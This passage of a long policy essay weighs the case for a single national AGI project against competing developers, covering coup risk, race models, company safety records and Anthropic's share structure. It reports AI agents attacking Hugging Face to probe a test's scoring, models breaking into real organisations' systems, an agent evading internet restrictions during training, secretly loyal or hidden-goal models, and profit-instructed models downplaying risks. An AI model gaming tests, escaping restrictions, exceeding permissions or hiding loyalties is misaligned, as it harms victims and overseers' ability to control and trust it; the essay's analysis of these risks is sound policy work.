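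His calculation treats the three attacks as independent. If the same agency protected all three companies in the same way, a thief who failed against one would probably fail against the others, and the total risk would be closer to 33% than to 70%. Hadshar expects that the government could give two to five projects the second-highest of the five security levels specialists commonly use, and perhaps the highest. Most companies could not reach those levels alone, so here too, having several developers is safe only if the state protects them.

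Davidson and Hadshar think centralising AI development would do more to stop other thieves than to stop China. Stronger security discourages criminal gangs, but China is more skilled and would have even more reason to try.

### Concentration of control

A single project would have more money and chips than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer independent experts would be able to expose its misconduct. Companies compete to sell better AI to more people at lower prices. A monopoly would lack that pressure, so the public would probably get weaker AI, get it later, and pay more for it. The project would probably also be closer to the government, because a president can take a much closer interest in one laboratory than in five.

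Good design could reduce all of these effects. The law could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, require the project to publish risk assessments, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But Davidson and Hadshar think such rules are a weaker check than competition, because a company can't abolish its rivals the way a government can repeal a rule. They have found no convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

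They mention one case in which centralising might spread power. If separate American companies would get so far ahead that the United States dominated the world, a slow national project might let China keep some power. They give this case little weight because it depends on many conditions.

On balance, Davidson and Hadshar think centralising is probably harmful, because it increases the chance of a coup or permanent dictatorship and leaves fewer people with a say in the future. But they are very unsure. They list several ways they could be wrong, such as regulation failing or China lacking the chips to respond, and they say readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good.

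One of their doubts concerns the chance that AI itself takes over, which they put below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. This matters a great deal. Suppose that a merger would halve the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of a human dictatorship from 5% to 15%, and that the two are equally bad. Somebody who starts with an 8% risk of AI takeover should oppose the merger, which removes 4 points of risk and adds 10. Somebody who starts with 40% should support it, since it removes 20 points and adds the same 10. (Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a merger would reduce the takeover risk much at all.)

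Supporters of a national project sometimes say that it will happen anyway, so people should concentrate on designing it well. One reason given is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Davidson and Hadshar reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers can divide the revenue and both cover their costs. That is true only if competition doesn't reduce the revenue much, but in Gans's model two sellers of the same safe AI drive its price almost to zero.

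Another version of the objection is that the first developer to automate AI research will leave everyone else behind. One proposal is to limit its lead with a law that would make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best one. But a government that wanted a national champion might not pass such a law.

### How AI could make a coup easier

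*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why concentrated control of AI might lead to dictatorship even in an established democracy. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs help from many people, who can refuse. In August 1991 the Soviet officials who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

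A plot is also harder to hide when it involves more people. If each person had a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot that needed 100 people would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needed five people and many obedient AI systems would have a 77% chance.

Only a state has an army and a civil service to automate. A head of government could do much of this lawfully, one department at a time, and call it modernisation. Companies can refuse to supply the systems or attach conditions, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Competition weakens this check, because a government refused by one company can go to another, but a state that owned the only developer would not need an outside company's agreement.

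A second route is secret loyalty. Someone who controls a model's training, such as a company's chief executive, a few of its engineers, an official in a state laboratory or an intruder, might teach it to favour a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. A company could do this without the state's knowledge and then sell the model to the state's own army, so private ownership is no protection. Having several developers offers some protection, because their experts could inspect one another's models and a hidden loyalty in one model would affect only part of the armed forces. Davidson and Hadshar concede that fierce competition might also help a plotter by giving a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks.

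Either kind of owner could take the third route, exclusive access to the best AI. A state laboratory could classify its strongest model, and a company could keep its own for internal use while selling weaker versions. The profit motive often discourages this, because a company with rivals loses money by withholding a product that customers want, while a tax-funded laboratory does not. But if a model can earn a company more by speeding up its research than by serving customers, the company has a financial reason to keep the model to itself.

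*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, whether they ran a company, a government project or part of the security services. An American victory in the race might then destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. But a head of government already commands the army, while a chief executive would have to defeat the state or capture it from within. Nationalising the only developer would remove this obstacle to seizing power.

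People who worry only about AI escaping human control also have a reason to fear a coup. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI with a great deal of power and could not easily have people supervise it. If the AI had hidden goals, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to pursue them.

### More developers, more chances of failure

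Scher's main reply is that several projects would take the same risk several times. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned AIs. One bad draw could be catastrophic, so he argues that people should draw as rarely as possible, inspect each ball carefully, and use any aligned AI to improve the odds before drawing again. If each draw had a 5% chance of disaster, five independent projects that each drew once would have about a 23% chance of causing at least one disaster.

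Scher argues that even five careful developers are more dangerous than one. This risk is separate from racing, which makes each developer less careful.

The argument relies on attack being easier than defence. Scher believes this because people die easily, threats against a few of them may be enough to gain control, and some new technologies, such as engineered viruses, seem to favour the attacker. An aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would therefore not help much. Hadshar answers that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She is more afraid of a misaligned AI with no equals than of one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

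A second invented example shows how much rides on this. Suppose that each project has a 40% chance of building an AI it can control, independently of the others:

- With one project, the chance of a good result is 40%.
- With five projects, if one controllable AI can protect everyone from the rest, the chance is 92%.
- With five projects, if one uncontrollable AI can ruin everything, the chance is 1%.

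Davidson thinks that for the next few years, one good project would help more than one bad project would hurt. A responsible company could find a way to align AI and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training creates dangerous systems, or prove that safe development is affordable. Scher gave these a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of making a real difference to catastrophic risk if they happened, but doubted that companies would share valuable secrets. Davidson accepts that the balance could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. A single controller would also have the most power to abuse at that stage, so having either one project or several would be risky.

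The urn comparison has two weaknesses as a case for a single owner. Developers use similar methods, and if they all make the same mistake, the later draws add less risk than the sum suggests. More importantly, having a single developer doesn't guarantee fewer draws. A national laboratory that trains ten successive models draws ten times, while five companies that need a regulator's permission may draw only twice. Scher would count regulation this strict as centralisation, because one authority decides who may train what. Davidson, who favours this kind of regulation, uses the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The comparison therefore supports one authority strictly controlling training, which some opponents of a single developer would accept.

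### Companies already hold concentrated power

The objection can also look unfair to the state. A few companies build frontier AI, at some of them a founder controls most of the shareholder votes, and the public elected none of the people in charge. A voter choosing between one elected government and five chief executives might reasonably prefer the government.

Davidson and Hadshar accept that if power will be highly concentrated anyway, centralising makes less difference. But five companies and a government can check one another. The government can investigate the companies or break them up, the companies can refuse the government's requests, and each company has rivals who would gain by exposing its misconduct. Merging the companies into a government monopoly would remove most of these checks. Elections would remain, but they restrain a government only as long as soldiers and officials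 are willing to enforce the results.

The reply is stronger if the companies are far apart. Scher notes that power is not very balanced unless the projects have similar capabilities. If one company is a year ahead when AI begins to automate research, its four competitors may soon be able to do little to check its power. Opponents of a single project therefore need American companies to stay close together so that none can dominate, but in the race model a close race is the dangerous kind. Their answer is again regulation that lets competitors stay close without racing. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, admits that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

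### A single project with narrow powers

A compromise is to centralise only the most dangerous part of the work. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a single body that would only pre-train models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The body could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend the profits on politics, and no American company could race it to build a larger model.

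This would deal well with the public's access to AI and the project's income, but it would do less to prevent coups. Someone inside the body could put a secret loyalty into the base model, and it might survive in the products of every company that adapted the model, as might an honest mistake. The companies' experts would have some chance of finding either if the law let them examine the weights and not just the model's answers.

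The companies would receive models close to the best, but the body would still have the best one to itself. A six-month delay matters little if progress is slow, but it could be decisive if AI is doing the research. The body would probably need its own AI researchers to improve and test its models, and the ability to do AI research is the one most likely to turn a small lead into a large one.

Someone would also have to keep the body within its limits. A government that owns the body can widen the body's powers in an emergency. An alliance on the Intelsat model would make this harder because other countries would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features would help less, since most of them guard against accidents rather than misuse by the people who control the project. The companies that sold the adapted models would still want profit and might remove precautions that annoyed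 their customers, so somebody would need to regulate them too.

Davidson and Hadshar also describe the reverse arrangement, in which several developers keep building models but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable ones. That body could abuse its position by favouring one developer, but it would not have a powerful AI of its own. So this arrangement seems the safer of the two, if officials can understand the models well enough to judge them from outside.

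### Spreading capability widely

Some people think even five developers are too few. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), starts from the fact that powerful states and companies need people's work, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people educated and content. If AI does the work, that reason disappears. The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

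Drago and Laine object to a national AGI project even if its leaders mean well, because it would control both technological progress and most of the economy, and they doubt that it would ever give up that power. They compare the project to the temporary dictatorship that Soviet communists promised, which was supposed to wither away and instead gave Stalin control of the state. They want to spread AI as widely as possible, with tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and models that small businesses can adapt with their own knowledge.

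The standard answer is that wide access spreads dangerous uses along with helpful ones. Suppose 100 million people can use a model capable of designing a pandemic, and one in 10 million of them would try, which makes ten attempts. If society's defences have a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, there is still a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. To bring this down to 1%, the defences would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

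Drago and Laine accept that there is a danger here, and their plan begins by addressing it. They want governments to pay for defences on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Companies that make DNA to order would screen their customers' requests, cities would monitor wastewater for new diseases, and AI would rewrite old software to remove its weaknesses. They add that these defences would protect liberty as well as lives, since a catastrophe would give governments a reason to seize control of AI.

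This plan has a serious timing problem. Wide access is much safer once the defences are in place, but companies release new models every few months, while a national programme of air filters and vaccine factories takes years. Drago and Laine expected people to remain economically useful for at least a few years, partly because measurements by the research group METR suggested that AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. The trend has since steepened. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the length of task AI could complete with 50% reliability had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. If that continues, there will be less time to build the defences and for people to gain a share of the new economy.

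Access to models alone would not make people equal, because computing power would still be unevenly spread, as Bostrom noted. A citizen with a good model on a laptop would be no match for a government with a million chips. Wide access might still help many citizens, journalists and opposition parties notice a plot early enough to do something about it.

A policy that withheld only the most dangerous abilities would avoid some of the harm on both sides. But an institution would have to decide which abilities those were and hold the models that had them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's worry about exclusive access would then apply to that institution, even if everyone else had excellent AI for ordinary purposes.

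### Which controllers the objection applies to

Premise 3 is that non-commercial controllers would do better than companies. The danger of a single controller is a strong reason to doubt that a government with a monopoly on powerful AI would do better, especially if it could also automate its army. A private monopoly would be dangerous for most of the same reasons, and so would a charity that left its competitors far behind. OpenAI's founders recognized this danger in 2017, when they refused to let Musk control a company that might build AGI.

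The objection is much weaker against non-commercial developers that have independent rivals. Public ownership doesn't require a monopoly, even within one country. The United States has had two competing nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952, and each reviews the other's work. Two public AI laboratories could similarly check each other's models for hidden loyalties. This would be better at catching a disloyal scientist than at stopping a disloyal president, because both laboratories would answer to the president. Laboratories owned by different countries, or by a mixture of states and charities, would be more independent.

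Dividing development among several independent laboratories creates a problem for people who want to take AI away from companies. In MAGIC and similar plans, the developer can be careful because it has no competitors. Several public laboratories might race for prestige or national advantage, and they would need a common authority to set limits. Supporters would then have to explain why that authority should govern public laboratories when it could license companies instead. The danger of a single controller is not a reason to prefer public laboratories, because a licensing authority could leave several developers in place under either kind of ownership.

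## 2023 to 2026: what commercial developers did when safety was costly

Reactors and nursing homes provide only indirect evidence of how AI companies will behave, but the companies have built up their own record since 2022. According to Premise 2, profit-seeking developers will take too few precautions. The best tests of this premise are cases where a company had promised to be careful and keeping that promise became expensive.

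### The releases that followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had comparable models but had not released them to the public, partly because it feared they would make false statements under its name. Its managers declared a "code red" within weeks, and in January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept when releasing AI.

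Google promised in its 2018 AI Principles to build and test its systems for safety. In March 2023 it opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public. Bloomberg reported a month later that employees who tried Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled colleagues who judged it unready. Google, which had labelled Bard an experiment, replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

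Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The Bing chatbot declared its love for a reporter and threatened other users. Within about ten days of the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. It said that long conversations could confuse the model and that it needed people to use the product in order to improve it.

Anthropic's conduct is harder to classify. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. Anthropic probably gave up a large commercial advantage by waiting, since ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot in the world. It began selling Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

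Google's change of policy is good evidence of a race, because it already had the technology and its reasons for caution when the competition changed in the winter of 2022. Anthropic's restraint lasted only until others had released similar products. But the likely harm from a chatbot in 2023 was small, and a company that will risk embarrassment to keep up with a rival might still refuse to risk a catastrophe.

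### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The promised 20% did not apply to computing power that OpenAI acquired later, so if OpenAI's total capacity grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. Even so, OpenAI could not use the team's chips to train or run a product while the team was using them.

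Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the team. Leike and Sutskever had left that month, and OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Altman did not dispute this and replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks.

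Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. Until Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and the documents said they could lose their equity if they refused.

This case supports premise 2 most directly. OpenAI had made a specific, public promise that would have cost money to keep, and people it was meant to help complained that they got too little computing power. Outsiders cannot tell how far short of the promise OpenAI fell without the team's computing records.

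### Shorter testing in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to examine its o3 model before the planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

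Google and Elon Musk's company xAI also released models without safety reports. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports on significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first report on it about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August.

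A shorter test is not necessarily worse, since automated tests can run thousands of questions overnight, but they mostly find problems somebody has already thought of. Testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's abilities, and they had less time to find unexpected ones in o3, a more capable model.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

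Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would leave the frontier to the developers with the weakest protections, and it recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The research centre GovAI largely agreed. It pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and thought a promise nobody would keep was worse than an honest statement of limits. It also warned that many companies had modelled their own policies on Anthropic's.

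Whether the argument is right depends on how Anthropic affects its rivals. Suppose Anthropic's next model would carry a 10% risk of disaster and a rival's would carry a 20% risk. Suppose also that both companies are equally likely to finish first, and that only the first model matters.

- If both continue, the overall risk is 15%.
- If Anthropic pauses, the rival finishes first and the risk is 20%.
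- If both continue, but the competition makes each of them hurry and adds 5 points to each model's risk, the overall risk is also 20%.

In the third case, Anthropic's participation does no good. The argument also works only if Anthropic is the more careful of the two, and every developer tends to believe that about itself. OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

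The new rule resembles the behaviour of the leader in the 2013 race model, which can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The rule is therefore strong evidence for the part of premise 2 about racing. It is weaker evidence that investors were responsible, because a charity with the same rivals and as much confidence in itself could have reasoned the same way. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, whereas outsiders learned of the missing computing power at OpenAI from departing staff and unnamed sources.

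### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the general public and gave access to selected companies and other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

This counts against premise 2, because Anthropic gave up sales to protect people who were mostly not its customers. In Gans's model of AGI, a profit-seeking company always sells the unrestricted version to whoever will pay most, but Anthropic did not do that here.

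The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Amodei said in May that usage had grown about eight times as fast as the company had planned, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone anyway. The organisations with access were also valuable customers, and the announcement publicised the model's power. None of this shows that Anthropic acted for commercial reasons, but it makes the decision weaker evidence of caution than it would have been if the loss had been large and certain.

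### The incidents and pauses of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and moved to contain them. METR investigated, and on 26 August it reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models it was preparing for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and on 3 September it began releasing a new one, GPT-6 Astra.

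Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were meant to be harmless but that the company had set up wrongly. The earliest of these tests was in April. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted its external tests of cyberattack abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

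On 20 September an OpenAI agent evaded restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run. By 25 September it had announced that it was also pausing all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which those models used tools. The Associated Press connected the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

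Three days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

These are real sacrifices, and a simple version of premise 2, in which companies always put the next release first, can't explain them. But each training pause came after the company's agents had already reached somebody else's computers.

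### Why the companies stopped

Customer demand is the easiest explanation for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that asks an agent to tidy its files does not want the agent to open its bank account. A model that exceeds its permissions is a defective product as well as a danger to others, so a company could refuse to release it even if it had no concern for outsiders. Customer demand explains the training pauses less well, because they applied largely to models that nobody could buy yet.

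Liability probably mattered somewhat. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with lawyers, unlike the scattered or future victims of some other harms. But the likely damages for a break-in are small compared with either company's revenue. The owners' own losses from a larger accident may have mattered more. If a two-week pause costs a $1 trillion company $500 million in delayed sales but removes a 0.1% chance of an accident that would destroy it, the pause prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so even a selfish owner would choose it.

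The timing is also consistent with fear of regulation. By September the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, and a senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to raise very large sums from investors, who would not have welcomed a forced shutdown. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, which a company might do because it believes in them or because it hopes to influence them.

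Conscience is the hardest motive to test, because in most of these cases a conscientious company and a prudent one would have done the same thing. The difference would show if a company accepted a large loss to prevent a harm that no customer, court or official was likely to notice, but outsiders rarely hear about such decisions. The closest example here is Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022, when nobody would have blamed it for selling a chatbot.

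The companies behaved worst where outsiders could see least. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how many chips its safety team received or how long its testers worked, whereas a break-in at another company was hard to hide. Nursing homes and nuclear reactors differ in a similar way. This suggests that premise 2 is right about safety cutbacks that outsiders can't see, but too pessimistic about dangers that have already become public. By the same reasoning, it would also be right about a catastrophe that came without a smaller, visible failure first.

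### Whether one company can slow down alone

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and he proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company.
2. The companies would coordinate the pace of their progress.
3. Countries would cooperate on the same aim.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Altman agreed that the industry had to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Employees also argued for pacing in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Their support matters more than most petitioners' because OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 that they could defeat the company's board by threatening to leave.

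Evaluators inside the companies would help each company tell whether its competitors are keeping an agreement to slow down, but they would not make it profitable for one company to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, when Anthropic filed to sell shares six weeks later, it told investors that it would accept the evaluators but that the rest of the plan had to apply across the industry. He also reports that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, the process Amodei wanted to pace, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

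Critics can reasonably call that a contradiction. A company might also believe both things at once, as a country can prepare for war while proposing disarmament. If Anthropic were offered a credible agreement, its decision on whether to sign would make it clearer which reading is right.

### Competition law

Such an agreement might be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among AI companies to delay their products could look like one. Safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court answered that nobody could defend such a ban by arguing that competition was itself harmful.

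There is good reason for the rule, because an agreement to go slowly can protect companies from having to improve. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI companies that agreed to delay new models could also use the same meetings to keep prices high.

Each company may still pause by its own decision. The companies can also share methods of testing with much less legal risk than they would run by agreeing on release dates. For anything closer to a common speed limit, they have several routes:

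- They can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve voluntary agreements and protect the participants from antitrust claims.
- Congress can pass an exemption.
- A regulator can impose the same limit on every company, so that they need no agreement.

All four depend on the government, so meeting Kaplan's objection to unilateral promises would require it to approve or set a limit, but not to own the developers. The American companies would still face foreign competitors that had not agreed to anything.

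### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is the most useful test of whether a profit-seeking developer can protect itself from the pressures in premise 2, because its seven founders designed it after working at OpenAI. Time reported that Amodei had written most of OpenAI's Charter. After OpenAI's board fired Altman, Anthropic's chief lawyer told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

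Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. There are five classes, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and other reporters explained from the prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
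| F (a single share) | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their special share, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, though some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. Issuing more shares does not reduce the 50.1%, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

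Each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven cast all their votes the same way, they would control about 61% of the total.

Founders of technology companies often keep control for ordinary business reasons. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's trust, which had already existed for years, is the unusual part. In the first of seven drafts of the prospectus, the trust held control without a founders' share. Anthropic added that share in a later draft, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

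### What the trust could do in a dispute

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, though it can't appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules usually require that committee to be made up of independent directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee.

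If the trustees want to stop the release of a dangerous model and the chief executive refuses, they can't dismiss him or give orders to the staff. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that the company's prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can replace the three directors whom they choose freely. If those three vote against the chief executive and the three directors whom the founders can elect support him, the result depends on the seventh director, whom the trustees may be unable to remove.

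Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, made the same point to the Associated Press. He said the trustees would have to go to the effort of removing directors and might not be able to remove a majority. The directors are also free to disagree with the trustees who chose them.

The trustees' independence is a strength, since they have no financial stake in the company. Their expertise is more doubtful. In late 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre on AI alignment. The four in office at the time of the filing were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Trustees can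 hire experts, but they would first have to recognise that the company's own account of a risk might be wrong.

OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, which Anthropic's trust can't, but unlike the trustees it could lose money by doing so.

### How the founders or the trust could lose power

The founders' share has no fixed end date. It lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. After that, Anthropic takes back the founders' share and the employees' Class E shares without paying for them. Dissolving the founders' joint company could also end the arrangement.

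The trust's share has no expiry date either. If it outlasts the founders' share, the trust will keep choosing most of the directors, and Class A shareholders will elect the rest. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need several years to replace all the shareholder-elected directors. The arrangement would protect the board from impatient investors whether the board is careful or careless.

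Until then, the trust is more vulnerable. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. At OpenAI in November 2023, a popular chief executive and his staff defeated a board that had more legal power than they did. Anthropic's rules in effect allow the same outcome. This may make a sudden crisis less likely, but the trust can't reliably check the founders if they and a loyal staff can overrule it.

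Anthropic has also planned for what happens if someone who does not support its mission acquires the trust's share. KSL reported that the directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public purpose.

### Amodei's pledge and the pressures that remain

Amodei has pledged not to bend to business pressure, and Anthropic's prospectus gives that pledge some support. It warned investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic also said that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported. These warnings do not commit Anthropic to caution, but they would make it harder for shareholders to complain that they had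 been misled if it held back a profitable model.

Mowshowitz read the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their models' restrictions if customers began to prefer Chinese models that answer any question. She also doubted that people in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about what benefits the public.

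The founders' votes prevent shareholders from removing them as long as the founders agree, but they don't protect them from other kinds of pressure. Anthropic has contracts for more than $600 billion of computing power and must pay for some of it even if it goes unused, according to IBTimes Australia. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate it would take about nine years to bring in $600 billion. The payments are spread over time and the company is growing very fast, but it can meet these commitments only by selling a great deal of AI, so a long pause could be dangerous for it even if every shareholder supported the pause.

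The founders' wealth is also at stake. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, each founder's shares would be worth roughly $21 billion. All seven have promised to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion. If a delayed release cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would have about $400 million less to keep and $1.7 billion less to give away. The promise weakens the selfish motive, but a founder who believes the donations will save lives has an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

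Public listing may improve disclosure. Gadinis expects investors to ask many questions and the company to answer them, and he thinks this could be as powerful as any of the formal safeguards. It would help most if investors asked about testing time and computing power for safety research, where the earlier promises were weakest, but they are more likely to ask about revenue.

### AI models told to pursue profit

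Some people may cite Eric So's *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) as further evidence that profit makes AI companies careless. The paper tested how AI models behave when instructed to maximise profit. Eight models each played a financial assistant at an invented company that makes cleaning products. Each model read one document containing an ambiguous warning sign, such as a rise in workplace accidents from one to two to four over three quarters, and a company expert's reassurance that nothing was wrong. The model then had to say how serious the problem was and whether the board should hear about it.

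So's experiment ran each of eight AI models with and without an extra paragraph saying that the model's main objective was to maximise the company's profitability. The paragraph also warned against both unnecessary alarms and missed risks. A panel of three AI models, one of them among the eight tested, judged the answers from 3,600 trials. With the paragraph, the proportion of answers that accepted the reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the proportion that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models nearly always acknowledged the risk, but with the profit objective they more often gave financial reasons for dismissing it.

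OpenAI's o4-mini changed most, by about 21 points, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly changed. When the danger was clear, every model reported it, whatever its instructions.

In a second experiment with four models, So removed the warning about unnecessary alarms and varied the objective:

| Objective | Change in answers that accepted the reassurance | Statistically significant? |
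|---|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 points | Yes |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points | Yes |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points | Yes |
| Use sound business judgement | +7.2 points | Yes |
| Pursue profit and safety | +6.4 points | Narrowly not |
| Pursue safety only | +0.6 points | No |

According to So, all of these except safety serve profit. But a ministry or a charity could also tell an AI model to be efficient, and in this experiment that instruction had at least as large an effect as the word "profit".

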